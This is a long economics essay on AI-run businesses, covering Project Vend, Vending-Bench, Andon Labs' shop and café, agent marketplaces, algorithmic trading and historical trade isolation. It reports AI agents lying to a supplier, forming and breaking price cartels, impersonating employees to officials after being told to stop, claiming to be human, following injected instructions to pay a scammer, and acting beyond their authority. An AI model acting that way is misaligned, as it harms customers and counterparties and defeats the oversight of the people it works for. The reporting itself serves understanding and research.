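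Even a large speed-up can have a small effect on the economy. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill a fifth of a job, it saves a tenth of the worker's time. If half of all workers save that much, the economy saves 5 per cent of its working time. Spread over ten years, that adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, after which growth returns to its previous rate.

The long historical record favours the lower estimates. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of an article by Jones, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that rate for long. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.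 People still had to do many essential tasks throughout this period, so the record, though good evidence about partial automation, is very weak evidence about full automation.

New technology can also take decades to have its full effect. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) gave the example of electric power, which American factories did not fully adopt until the 1940s, about 70 years after Edison's first experiments with lighting. Owners had to rebuild their factories around the new motors before they gained much. Disappointing productivity figures in the first few years of AI would therefore be compatible with either a large or a small gain later.

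A fast-growing AI-run sector would also be hard to detect in national statistics while it was small. In the opening calculation, the whole economy grows by 2.18 per cent in the first year if AI-run firms grow by 20 per cent, and by 2.05 per cent if they grow by 7 per cent. That difference of 0.13 percentage points is too small to detect reliably among a national economy's usual fluctuations. After ten years, the rates would be 2.9 and 2.1 per cent, a difference that is easier to see but could have other explanations. Growth figures for the AI-run firms themselves would be much more informative, if statisticians could identify those firms.

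Another problem is that nearly all the current data come from people using AI in human-run firms, which is close to Tool World. Sytsma cites studies suggesting that today's AI mostly complements human work, and he acknowledges that Agent World would grow much more slowly if that remained true. Such studies can measure how useful AI tools are, but not how firms would perform if AI made the decisions.

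### What handing over decisions would add

None of these models separates the gain from letting AI make decisions from the gain from letting it do tasks. Agent World differs from Tool World in having artificial workers, artificial researchers and agents that multiply, all at once. The equations contain no managers, so output would be the same even if all the agents took orders from people.

The ten-task example can at least show when delegating decisions to AI would matter. Suppose the tenth task is deciding what to make, and engineers have automated the other nine. With 900 machines, letting AI decide adds nothing to output, because there are enough people to do it. With 9,900 machines, it raises output from 550 to 1,000, and with 99,900 it raises output almost elevenfold. Decisions that take little working time today could therefore become the main limit on a highly automated economy. The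 limit would be tighter if few people were good at deciding. For example, if only 10 of the 100 workers could do the tenth task, output could never exceed 100 without AI making decisions.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a similar reason to expect slow gains in research. Computers do the calculations almost instantly, but people still have to choose which hypothesis to test. Korinek and Suh consider tasks that society might reserve for people even when machines could do them, such as judging and lawmaking. Wages could keep growing if enough work were reserved, whereas slowing automation in general would cost an increasing share of output. But their model doesn't distinguish decisions from other kinds of reserved work.

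Delegation could also save time even if it didn't improve any decisions. If a project has ten steps that each take an AI system an hour, and a manager approves each step the next working morning, the project takes two weeks instead of ten hours. A firm that designs products without the approvals could respond to its customers much sooner, but it would discover a bad decision only after several more steps had built on it. To measure the net gain, researchers would have to give two groups of similar firms the same AI systems for the same tasks and require human approval in only one group.

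If the example is roughly right, human-run firms could get most of the benefit of AI in the early years by using it for tasks. AI-run firms would pull ahead later, once machines were so plentiful that waiting for a person to decide was the most expensive part of production.

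## What AI-run businesses and automated markets have shown

No researcher has yet compared matched firms that differ only in whether a person approves the decisions. The closest evidence comes from a few very small businesses that AI developers have handed over to AI agents as experiments. Markets such as share trading, in which software makes most of the decisions and people own the software, provide a longer record.

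### A shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

The best-documented test is described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, put the Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The AI agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Its instructions, quoted in part in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People stocked the shelves, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

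Claudius lost money in this first phase. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it sold tungsten cubes, a fad among the staff, for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist, and at one point it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. On an item that costs $10 and normally sells for $12, that discount means a loss of $1. When an employee questioned this, the agent announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

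For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. By December 2025 the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and it rarely had a week with a loss. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds, which give up all the revenue from a sale. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses, a problem that Catalini and colleagues worry about when one AI system checks another. Anthropic suspects that the business made money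 in spite of the chief executive. A third agent, whose separate job was making T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful.

The agents still needed a lot of help. People approved purchases and delivered the goods. An employee had to stop the agents from signing a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law bans. After a report of theft, the shopkeeper offered a staff member $10 an hour to act as a guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

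Anthropic admits that the better results came partly from friendlier customers, since its staff had grown tired of tricking the agent. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* were still willing to trick it when they got a vending machine of their own. The agent spent its $1,000 on purchases including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It went bankrupt after the journalists talked it into giving away its stock.

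By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said he didn't think people could run the office vending machine much better than the AI did. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that AI could already run a vending business and was two years from being able to run something like Walmart and five from health care. He has a commercial interest in these predictions, because his company has since begun to offer software for running any organisation autonomously.

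### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs also built a simulation, Vending-Bench, to test many models on the same business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, haggling with suppliers and setting prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries go missing and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

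Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500, Futurism reported. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly eight times Claude's result, though an ordinary human shopkeeper might do much worse. The estimate is still hard to reconcile with Petersson's view that people could hardly improve on AI, unless the real machine in the office is much easier to run than the simulated one.

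In a version called Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores, because income in Arena depends on what competitors do.

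Higher earnings have often gone with worse conduct. Claude World recounts that Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent price cut after telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it had also been ordering from others. Its successor Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But this pattern doesn't always hold. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) repeats a point made by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Arena with clean tactics.

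### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a real shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, prints and games. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

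After five months, the shop had a little over $60,000 left. It had taken in about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

The real loss is probably larger than the $40,000 fall in the balance, because Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs separately. With sales of $20,000, that fall implies spending of about $60,000. Rent is $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), or $37,500 over five months. Rent and AI together come to $57,500, which leaves only $2,500 for stock, decoration and two full-time employees' pay.

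The shop's sales of about $4,000 a month would not cover its rent even if the AI were free. Part of the problem is that Luna charges $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and the shop stocks few things people need. A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Most of Luna's mistakes are failures of memory or of knowledge about its surroundings. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and that it mixed up the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. It also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked an employee to pick it up.

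People still did much of the managing when Luna first dismissed an employee. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs finally asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. Andon Labs also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

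An AI agent runs Andon Market's daily operations, but people chose the type of business and can overrule the agent. Axel Backlund, the other founder, told reporters that people always supervise high-stakes decisions, according to World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*. One employee said he felt almost as if he were running the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. That may be unfair to the research, but a company that gains from publicity can afford to lose money on a shop in a way that an ordinary owner can't.

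### A café with an AI manager

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by another agent, Mona. Baristas make the coffee, while Mona hires them, plans the menu and orders supplies. Mona activates about every 30 minutes to handle messages and make decisions, so Business Today (2026) points out that it is probably inactive when a customer walks in.

*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the café's starting money had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 kronor by June. Mona, the AI running the café, had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). It took a booking for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged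 a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody could let the driver in. It also wrote to alcohol licensing officials under the name of an Andon Labs employee. After staff told it to stop, it did so again under a different employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

Andon Labs then replaced the Gemini model behind Mona with GPT-5.5, and later with a newer OpenAI model. The agent monitored stock more closely, but the business did not recover. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, November 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

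One reason was a decision Mona had made in the summer, when unsold pastries were going to waste. Mona stopped ordering fresh food and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that doesn't spoil, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*. Lunchtime customers looked at the empty counter and left. If a bun costs 10 kronor and sells for 40, a café that buys 20 and sells 12 throws away eight but still makes 280 kronor. Buying none avoids the waste but also gives up the profit. A human manager could make the same mistake, but she would see the customers leaving.

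It is hard to say how badly Mona did compared with a person, because nobody opened a similar café under a human manager for comparison. Many new cafés lose money in their first year. But Mona's errors are still informative, because few look like those of an inexperienced human.

These tests also depend on the human economy around them. Luna buys much of its stock from Amazon at prices set by other people's trading, relies on a city to collect its rubbish, and has an owner who covers its losses. An agent that ran the shop perfectly would show that AI could manage a shop within a human economy, but not whether thousands of such agents could supply each other. A few experiments have begun to look at that question.

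### Agents that trade with each other

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), researchers at Microsoft built a simulated market where 100 customer agents ordered meals and home repairs from 300 business agents. The best models got close to the best possible results when the customer agents received a good shortlist, but did worse in more realistic conditions. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which gave businesses 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying quickly as from offering better quality. Some agents also sent money to a dishonest seller after reading instructions hidden in its messages, though agents using other models did not.

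If real customers' agents behaved like this, sellers would invest in answering quickly and neglect the food. Since all the models had this bias toward the first offer, their mistakes would not average out in a larger market.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a budget of $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their Claude agents then wrote the advertisements, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees handed over the goods.

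Anthropic ran parallel versions of the experiment in which some employees had a stronger model than others. The stronger agents closed more deals and got better prices, whether buying or selling. People with the weaker agents hardly noticed. A few dollars on a second-hand bicycle don't matter much, but the same disadvantage on a wage or rent would, and an owner who didn't know her agent was weak would have no reason to replace it. Agents that bargain with strangers face a harder test, because these employees were colleagues trading things they could do without, and nobody was trying to cheat.

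### How well teams of agents work

Patel's fully automated firm and the models of Imas and colleagues both depend on how well AI agents cooperate, and early results were poor. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) studied seven open-source systems in which several agents share a task such as writing software. The systems failed on between 41 and 87 per cent of tasks, though these rates can't be used to rank them because the tasks differed. The researchers sorted the failures in the records into 14 types. Many came from vague instructions or from agents that ignored or misunderstood each other, and others from finishing without a proper check.

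*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) reports a more controlled test, which compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task, using similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at once, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

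A fixed budget helps to explain this. If the budget is 12,000 words of reasoning, a single agent can use them all on the plan. Three agents get 4,000 words each, and if half of those go on messages, they have 6,000 in total for the plan. Splitting the work can still be worthwhile if the agents work in parallel, but not if the third has to wait for the second. A firm with plenty of compute could raise the budget, so the result partly reflects the limit on compute.

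Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents brought little benefit once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. As models improve, teams of agents could therefore become less useful for some work.

Both papers tested models that are now old. Evidence from 2026 suggests that stronger models have reduced some of these problems without removing them. Andon Labs' shop and café each use a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customers and deliveries, which has kept them open for months. But when about 25 journalists sent requests to a similar agent in mid-2026, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had never made, and ordered everything at once the night before the event. Managing a business involves many tasks, and Petersson said the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred.

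### Share trading after the traders left

Securities trading is the largest market in which software already makes most of the second-to-second decisions. Goldman Sachs had 600 people trading shares at its New York headquarters in 2000. By 2017 it had two, along with about 200 computer engineers (Byrnes, 2017, *As Goldman Embraces Automation, Even the Masters of the Universe Are Threatened*). Exchanges replaced most of their trading floors with computers over roughly the same period.

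Investors gained from cheaper trading. The main cost is often the spread, the gap between the prices at which one can buy and sell a share at the same moment. Buying and immediately reselling 1,000 shares costs $62.50 with a spread of 6.25 cents and $10 with a spread of 1 cent. US exchanges' switch from fractions to cents in 2001 made such narrow spreads possible, so software was not the only cause. To isolate the effect of software, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used the fact that the New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes for different shares at different times in 2003. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed the spreads of large companies' shares but had no clear benefit for small companies' shares.

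Automation also allowed a new kind of accident. On 6 May 2010, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. US regulators explained what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly traded them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

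The exchange's system then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Meanwhile, many firms had switched off the software they used to trade individual shares, and some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators have since introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares.

None of the programs involved had to malfunction. Each followed a rule that made sense as long as the others behaved normally, which resembles the process that worries Critch. But the repair relied on features of share trading that most of the economy lacks: everyone could see the price within seconds, a single authority could stop the market, and cancelling a trade left both parties roughly where they had started. If AI-run suppliers sent a hospital no insulin for a week, the harm to patients could not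 be undone in this way.

Faulty software can also destroy a firm. In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after a bad update, and a competitor took it over the following year.

All this software is narrow. General-purpose language models have made a less impressive start as traders. In late 2025, the company Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for about two weeks in a contest called Alpha Arena. Two made money and the other four lost roughly 30 to 60 per cent. Two weeks is far too short to distinguish skill from luck.

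The most useful fact for the dispute about displacement is that Goldman Sachs replaced nearly all its share traders with software, while the managers who bought the software remained in charge. The software took over a job in which success could be measured within seconds, and the human-run firms that adopted it survived.

### Algorithms that set prices

Pricing software can earn firms more money without making them more efficient. In a 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available around 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. In places with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent about a year after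 both did. The delay suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, though the researchers could not observe the programs directly.

Simulations show that pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other over a very large number of rounds. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish a rival that cut its price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents built on GPT-4 settled on high prices much faster, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

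The models of 2026 fix prices by explicit agreement rather than by trial and error. In Vending-Bench Arena, Opus 4.6 got all three of its competitors to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

These agreements do not always last. In the July contest, all three agents bought drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it lowered its price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). Suppose 300 customers want a drink and all buy the cheapest. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each gets 100 customers and makes $65. If one drops to $2.14, it gets all 300 and makes $192, until the others respond. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements during the contest, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechFeed. Opus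 5 also became a wholesaler without being told to, and offered competitors a discount if they followed its retail prices.

According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, the agents knew they were in a simulation and might behave differently in a real market with real courts. Petersson doubts that anyone should rely on that possibility, because nobody has shown that models treat simulations and real markets differently. Real firms have already faced legal action for less serious conduct. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and in 2025 the company agreed to limit its use of competing landlords' private data.

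Cartels among AI-run sellers could keep some human-run firms in business. If the AI-run sellers competed hard, the price of a drink might fall to $1.60, and a human seller who needed a margin of 50 cents a bottle to cover her other costs would have to close. If they instead agreed to charge $2.15, she could stay open. Consumers would then be paying for her survival, and she would depend on the agents to keep prices high.

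### Albania's AI minister

A government has also tried handing decisions to AI, at least in name. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a computer program called Diella minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government contracts completely free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the website where Albanians apply for official documents.

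Albanian law expects ministers to be human, so a decree made Rama responsible for the program. At the time of the appointment, the government did not explain what human oversight there would be, or how it would stop people from manipulating the software. Losing bidders presumably have to complain to a person.

In December 2025, prosecutors had the heads of the state agency that built Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts. The accusations concerned the agency's own contracts and don't show that Diella made a bad decision, but they illustrate a weakness in the plan. Suppose software gives a contract to the cheapest bidder with at least ten years' experience. An official can no longer choose the winner, but he can raise the requirement to twelve years if only his friend meets it. Whoever writes the requirements still has most of the power, so the software could prevent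 this kind of corruption only if it controlled them too.

There is no good evidence yet that Diella has reduced corruption or costs, so we can learn little from the case about how well a program could govern. To show whether it has reduced either, Albania would have to publish comparable figures on the number of bidders and the prices paid before and after the change.

### Whether firms that use AI cut staff

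Companies that cut staff after adopting AI get most of the attention. Bird, a Dutch-founded company that handles messages between businesses and their customers, had more than 1,000 employees in 2022 and about 120 by September 2026, according to Infostart. Its founder says AI lets the remaining staff do work that used to need specialists or whole teams. But the first cuts came because the company had grown too fast and failed to integrate parts of its business. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Klarna later gave human agents a larger role again.

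Larger samples suggest the opposite. *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?* (Solis, 2026) summarises a study of nearly 22,000 American companies by researchers at Ramp and Revelio Labs. Companies that invested most heavily in generative AI increased their white-collar staff by 10.2 per cent over the first two years, and entry-level staff by 12 per cent. Those that invested less did not differ significantly from the control group.

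AI may not have caused the hiring. Nearly all the growth was in the technology sector, and the companies that grew most tended to be small and backed by venture capital. Such companies often hire quickly and buy new software at the same time. The growth began six to twelve months after the companies adopted AI. That timing is consistent with AI helping them expand, but also with companies raising money, buying AI first and then hiring.

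Even if AI did cause adopters to hire more people, total employment could fall. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, takes customers from the other and grows to 110, while its competitor shrinks to 70. A study of adopters would find that AI increases staff by 10 per cent, although the two firms together employ 20 fewer people. It would also miss firms that start with hardly any employees and so never lay anyone off.

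Studies of whole occupations avoid part of this problem. In August 2026, Stanford researchers updated the work on young employees that Catalini and colleagues cite. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. They found no widespread job losses, and Yale's Budget Lab reports no clear effect of AI on total employment or unemployment. This shortfall among young workers and the rise in entry-level jobs at heavy adopters can both be real, because the adopters were mostly young technology companies, while the exposed occupations include people at every kind of firm.

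Almost all of these firms are human-run, so they show how human managers use AI, not what AI managers would do with staff. Petersson expects the threat to established companies to come from new ones with almost no people. The few AI-run businesses employ people because an agent can't put goods on a shelf or make coffee. But Andon Labs guarantees the workers' wages whatever the agent earns, so these businesses can't show how many people an AI-run firm would employ if it had to pay them from its own sales.

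## What happened when less productive economies met more productive ones

There is some historical evidence of what happens to an economy when its neighbour is much more productive, although people ran both sides in every case. Japan and the United States each had a period with hardly any foreign trade, so economists can estimate what isolation cost them. East Germany is an example of what can happen to firms when a government opens their market overnight. The Amish in North America have rejected much of their neighbours' technology for more than a century.

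### Japan's two centuries of isolation

From 1639, Japan's rulers let only a few Dutch and Chinese merchants trade with the country. By the mid-1840s, its exports came to about one cent per person a year. Japan also missed most of the industrial revolution. Between the 1780s and 1840, new machines in the West cut the real price of cotton cloth by three-quarters, while the Japanese went on spinning and weaving by hand. Japan's economy still grew in this period, by an estimated 0.15 to 0.4 per cent per person a year.

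Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, estimate how much Japan was losing by staying closed to trade. They use prices mostly from 1851–53, when the country was still closed, and the quantities it traded in 1868–75, when it was open but had imported very little Western machinery. They reduce the later quantities to allow for growth between the two periods and value them at the earlier prices.

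Suppose that in a closed country a bolt of cloth costs 10 and a bale of silk costs 20. After opening to trade, the country exports 5 bales and imports 16 bolts. At the old prices, it gives up silk worth 100 for cloth worth 160, a gain of 60. If its income is 1,000, isolation was costing it at most 6 per cent of income. The true figure may be lower, because moving weavers into silk production can reduce the value of the country's output at the old prices.

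Bernhofen and Brown estimate that Japan's gain from trade was at most 8 to 9 per cent of GDP. They attribute nearly two-thirds of this to woollen cloth and muskets, which Japan did not produce. That part of the estimate is also the least certain, because they had to infer the prices from the small amounts that the Dutch and Chinese had sold there. Still, it suggests that a human economy closed to AI-made goods might suffer more from lacking things it couldn't make at all, such as new medicines, than from paying more for bread.

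The estimate leaves out what Japan later learned from abroad, which Bernhofen and Brown think probably mattered much more. An older study by J. Richard Huber put the gain from opening to trade as high as 65 per cent. Bernhofen and Brown reject that figure, partly because Huber's period runs into the late 1870s, when Western technology was starting to arrive, and partly because he measured urban wages instead of the whole economy's income.

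Opening to foreign trade forced many people in Japan to change their work, but it did not destroy the economy. Up to a fifth of the mostly rural labour force stopped making cotton textiles. Silk production more than doubled within ten years, and by the early 1870s Japan was exporting over 90 per cent of its tea. The gains were uneven, and one historian estimates that urban day labourers' real wages fell by half.

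Japan could adjust because foreigners wanted its silk and tea. By the time nylon replaced silk in stockings in the twentieth century, Japan had other exports. AI-run firms might be able to make a substitute for anything people sell, so people might not find another product that pays enough to live on.

Japan's isolation also ended for military reasons. An American naval squadron arrived in 1853, and the treaties that followed barred Japan from charging tariffs above about 5 per cent. Western ships shelled Shimonoseki in 1864 when some Japanese resisted. Two centuries of self-sufficiency had kept the country fed but left it with outdated weapons. This part of the comparison applies well to AI, because a human economy that did without advanced AI would depend on its neighbour's restraint.

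### The American embargo of 1807–1809

The United States closed itself off by choice in December 1807, when Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. President Thomas Jefferson had requested the ban to protect the ships from the British navy and to pressure Britain to leave them alone.

*The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) estimates the cost of the embargo from the change in prices. American exports such as cotton and flour piled up at home, and their prices fell by about 27 per cent. Imports became scarce, and their prices rose by about 33 per cent. In 1807, Americans imported goods worth $85 million for their own use and earned $91 million from exports and shipping. At the embargo's prices, the same imports would have cost $113 million and the same exports and shipping would have earned $66 million, a gap of $47 million.

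This overstates the loss because people change what they make and buy when prices change, so Irwin subtracts about $5 million for substitution. He subtracts another $9 million for customs duties on goods that still arrived and for the imbalance in trade. The remaining $33 million was 4.9 per cent of the country's output, with a range of 4.2 to 5.5 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, Irwin (2001), estimated the loss at about 8 per cent, so the figure is only rough.

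Complete isolation would have cost more, since imports fell by only about half in 1808, according to official figures. But the embargo lasted only fourteen months, so Americans had little time to build factories. A longer embargo might have cost less each year as they learned to make more of what they had previously imported.

American voters would not accept even a 5 per cent loss. The House of Representatives had passed the embargo by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. Members from New England, where many merchants lived, voted 28 to 1 against it. The embargo had also failed to change British policy, so cost was not the only reason for repeal. But the episode shows that a boundary that costs a country little on average can still ruin enough people to cause its repeal.

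The productivity gap between Britain and the United States was small compared with the gap people expect between AI-run and human-run firms. Irwin compares the embargo's effect on prices to an import tariff of at least 60 per cent. If AI-run firms charged one-tenth of human prices, closing the border would be like imposing a 900 per cent tariff.

The estimates can't simply be scaled up to cover a gap that large. Suppose people spend 10 per cent of their income on clothes, and outsiders sell clothes at half the domestic price. People who bought the same clothes from outsiders would save 5 per cent of their income. If they instead spent as much as before, they would get twice as many clothes, and the extra ones would have cost them 10 per cent of their income at home. The loss from isolation is therefore between 5 and 10 per cent of income, depending on how many more clothes people would want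 at the lower price. If outsiders charged one-tenth of the domestic price, the range would widen to 9 to 90 per cent.

### East Germany's sudden opening

On 1 July 1990, East Germany adopted the West German mark and removed its barriers to trade. Its industrial output fell by 35 per cent that month. The two Germanies united in October, and by December the East was producing less than half as many goods as in 1989, according to Akerlof, Rose and colleagues (1991), in *East Germany in from the Cold*. The slump continued, and Burda and Hunt (2001), in *From Reunification to Economic Integration*, report that between 1989 and 1992 eastern GDP fell by roughly 30 per cent and employment by 35 per cent.

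Akerlof and colleagues give two reasons. Customers turned to Western goods they had never been able to buy before, and most eastern firms' production costs were higher than world market prices.

In unpublished records, government planners had noted how many East German marks each of 116 industrial conglomerates spent to earn one West German mark abroad. The average in 1989 was 3.73. Akerlof and colleagues adjusted this figure for the lower business taxes, cheaper imported materials and higher wages that followed the currency union, and found that the average conglomerate still had to spend 1.84 marks on running costs for every mark it earned. Only 14 of the conglomerates, which employed 8 per cent of the workers, could cover their running costs. The camera maker Pentacon had spent 7.04 East German marks for each West German one and went into liquidation within months.

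Trade theory predicts that a country that opens its markets will lose some industries and expand others, as Japan did, but in East Germany every major industrial sector shrank.

### Whether lower wages would have saved the firms

Akerlof and colleagues attribute the difference to wages. The two governments converted East German wages into West German marks at one for one, although planners had valued a West German mark at 4.4 eastern ones in foreign trade. Industrial wages also rose by 42 per cent between early 1990 and October of that year, as unions pressed for western pay. Hunt (2009), in *What Happened to the Blooming Landscapes?*, also thinks the unions' wage increases contributed to the sharp rise in unemployment. She notes that many economists partly attribute the initial collapse to the exchange rate.

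Akerlof and colleagues calculate that firms employing 37 per cent of East Germany's industrial workforce could have covered their running costs if labour had cost half as much, and firms employing 77 per cent could have done so if it had cost a quarter as much. Most East German industry could therefore have competed at a low enough wage, as the argument from comparative advantage implies.

But that wage was only about 390 marks a month, a quarter of the 1,545 marks that the average industrial worker in the East earned in October 1990. The average West German had earned about 3,200 the year before. Few people would have worked for 390 marks when they could move west or claim unemployment benefit. Akerlof and colleagues therefore proposed that the government pay part of each worker's wage. They expected this to cost very little, because the government would otherwise be supporting the same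 people without work.

The richer economy gave workers an alternative to their jobs, and people living alongside an AI-run economy might not have one. Their firms could then survive by paying very little, as long as the pay covered food and rent. A high survival rate among human-run firms would not by itself mean that their workers were doing well.

Czechoslovakia tried the opposite policy and sharply devalued its currency. By Burda and Hunt's figures, Czech output fell by about 15 per cent between 1989 and 1992, and employment by about 9 per cent. That slump was much milder than East Germany's, although the two countries differed in other ways, including that Czechs could not move to a richer part of their own country. The cheap currency also let weak Czech firms put off reforms, which contributed to a banking crisis in 1996–97.

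Having its own currency could protect a human economy in the same way, by making its goods cheaper to outsiders and imports more expensive. This would help only if outsiders wanted something that people made. A devaluation can lower the price of human work, but a human-built computer would still be worse than an AI-built one.

### Transfers and migration

Most East Germans became better off even though most of their old firms did not survive. Burda and Hunt cite a study in which 81 per cent of East Germans saw their incomes rise during the transition. By 1998, consumption per person in the East was 73 per cent of the western level, while output per person was only 66 per cent. The West paid for the difference with transfers that came to more than 1.5 trillion marks between 1990 and 2000 and still cost about 5 per cent of German GDP a year at the end of that period. According to Sinn's *Germany's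 Economic Unification* (2002), every third mark that people spent in the East came from the West.

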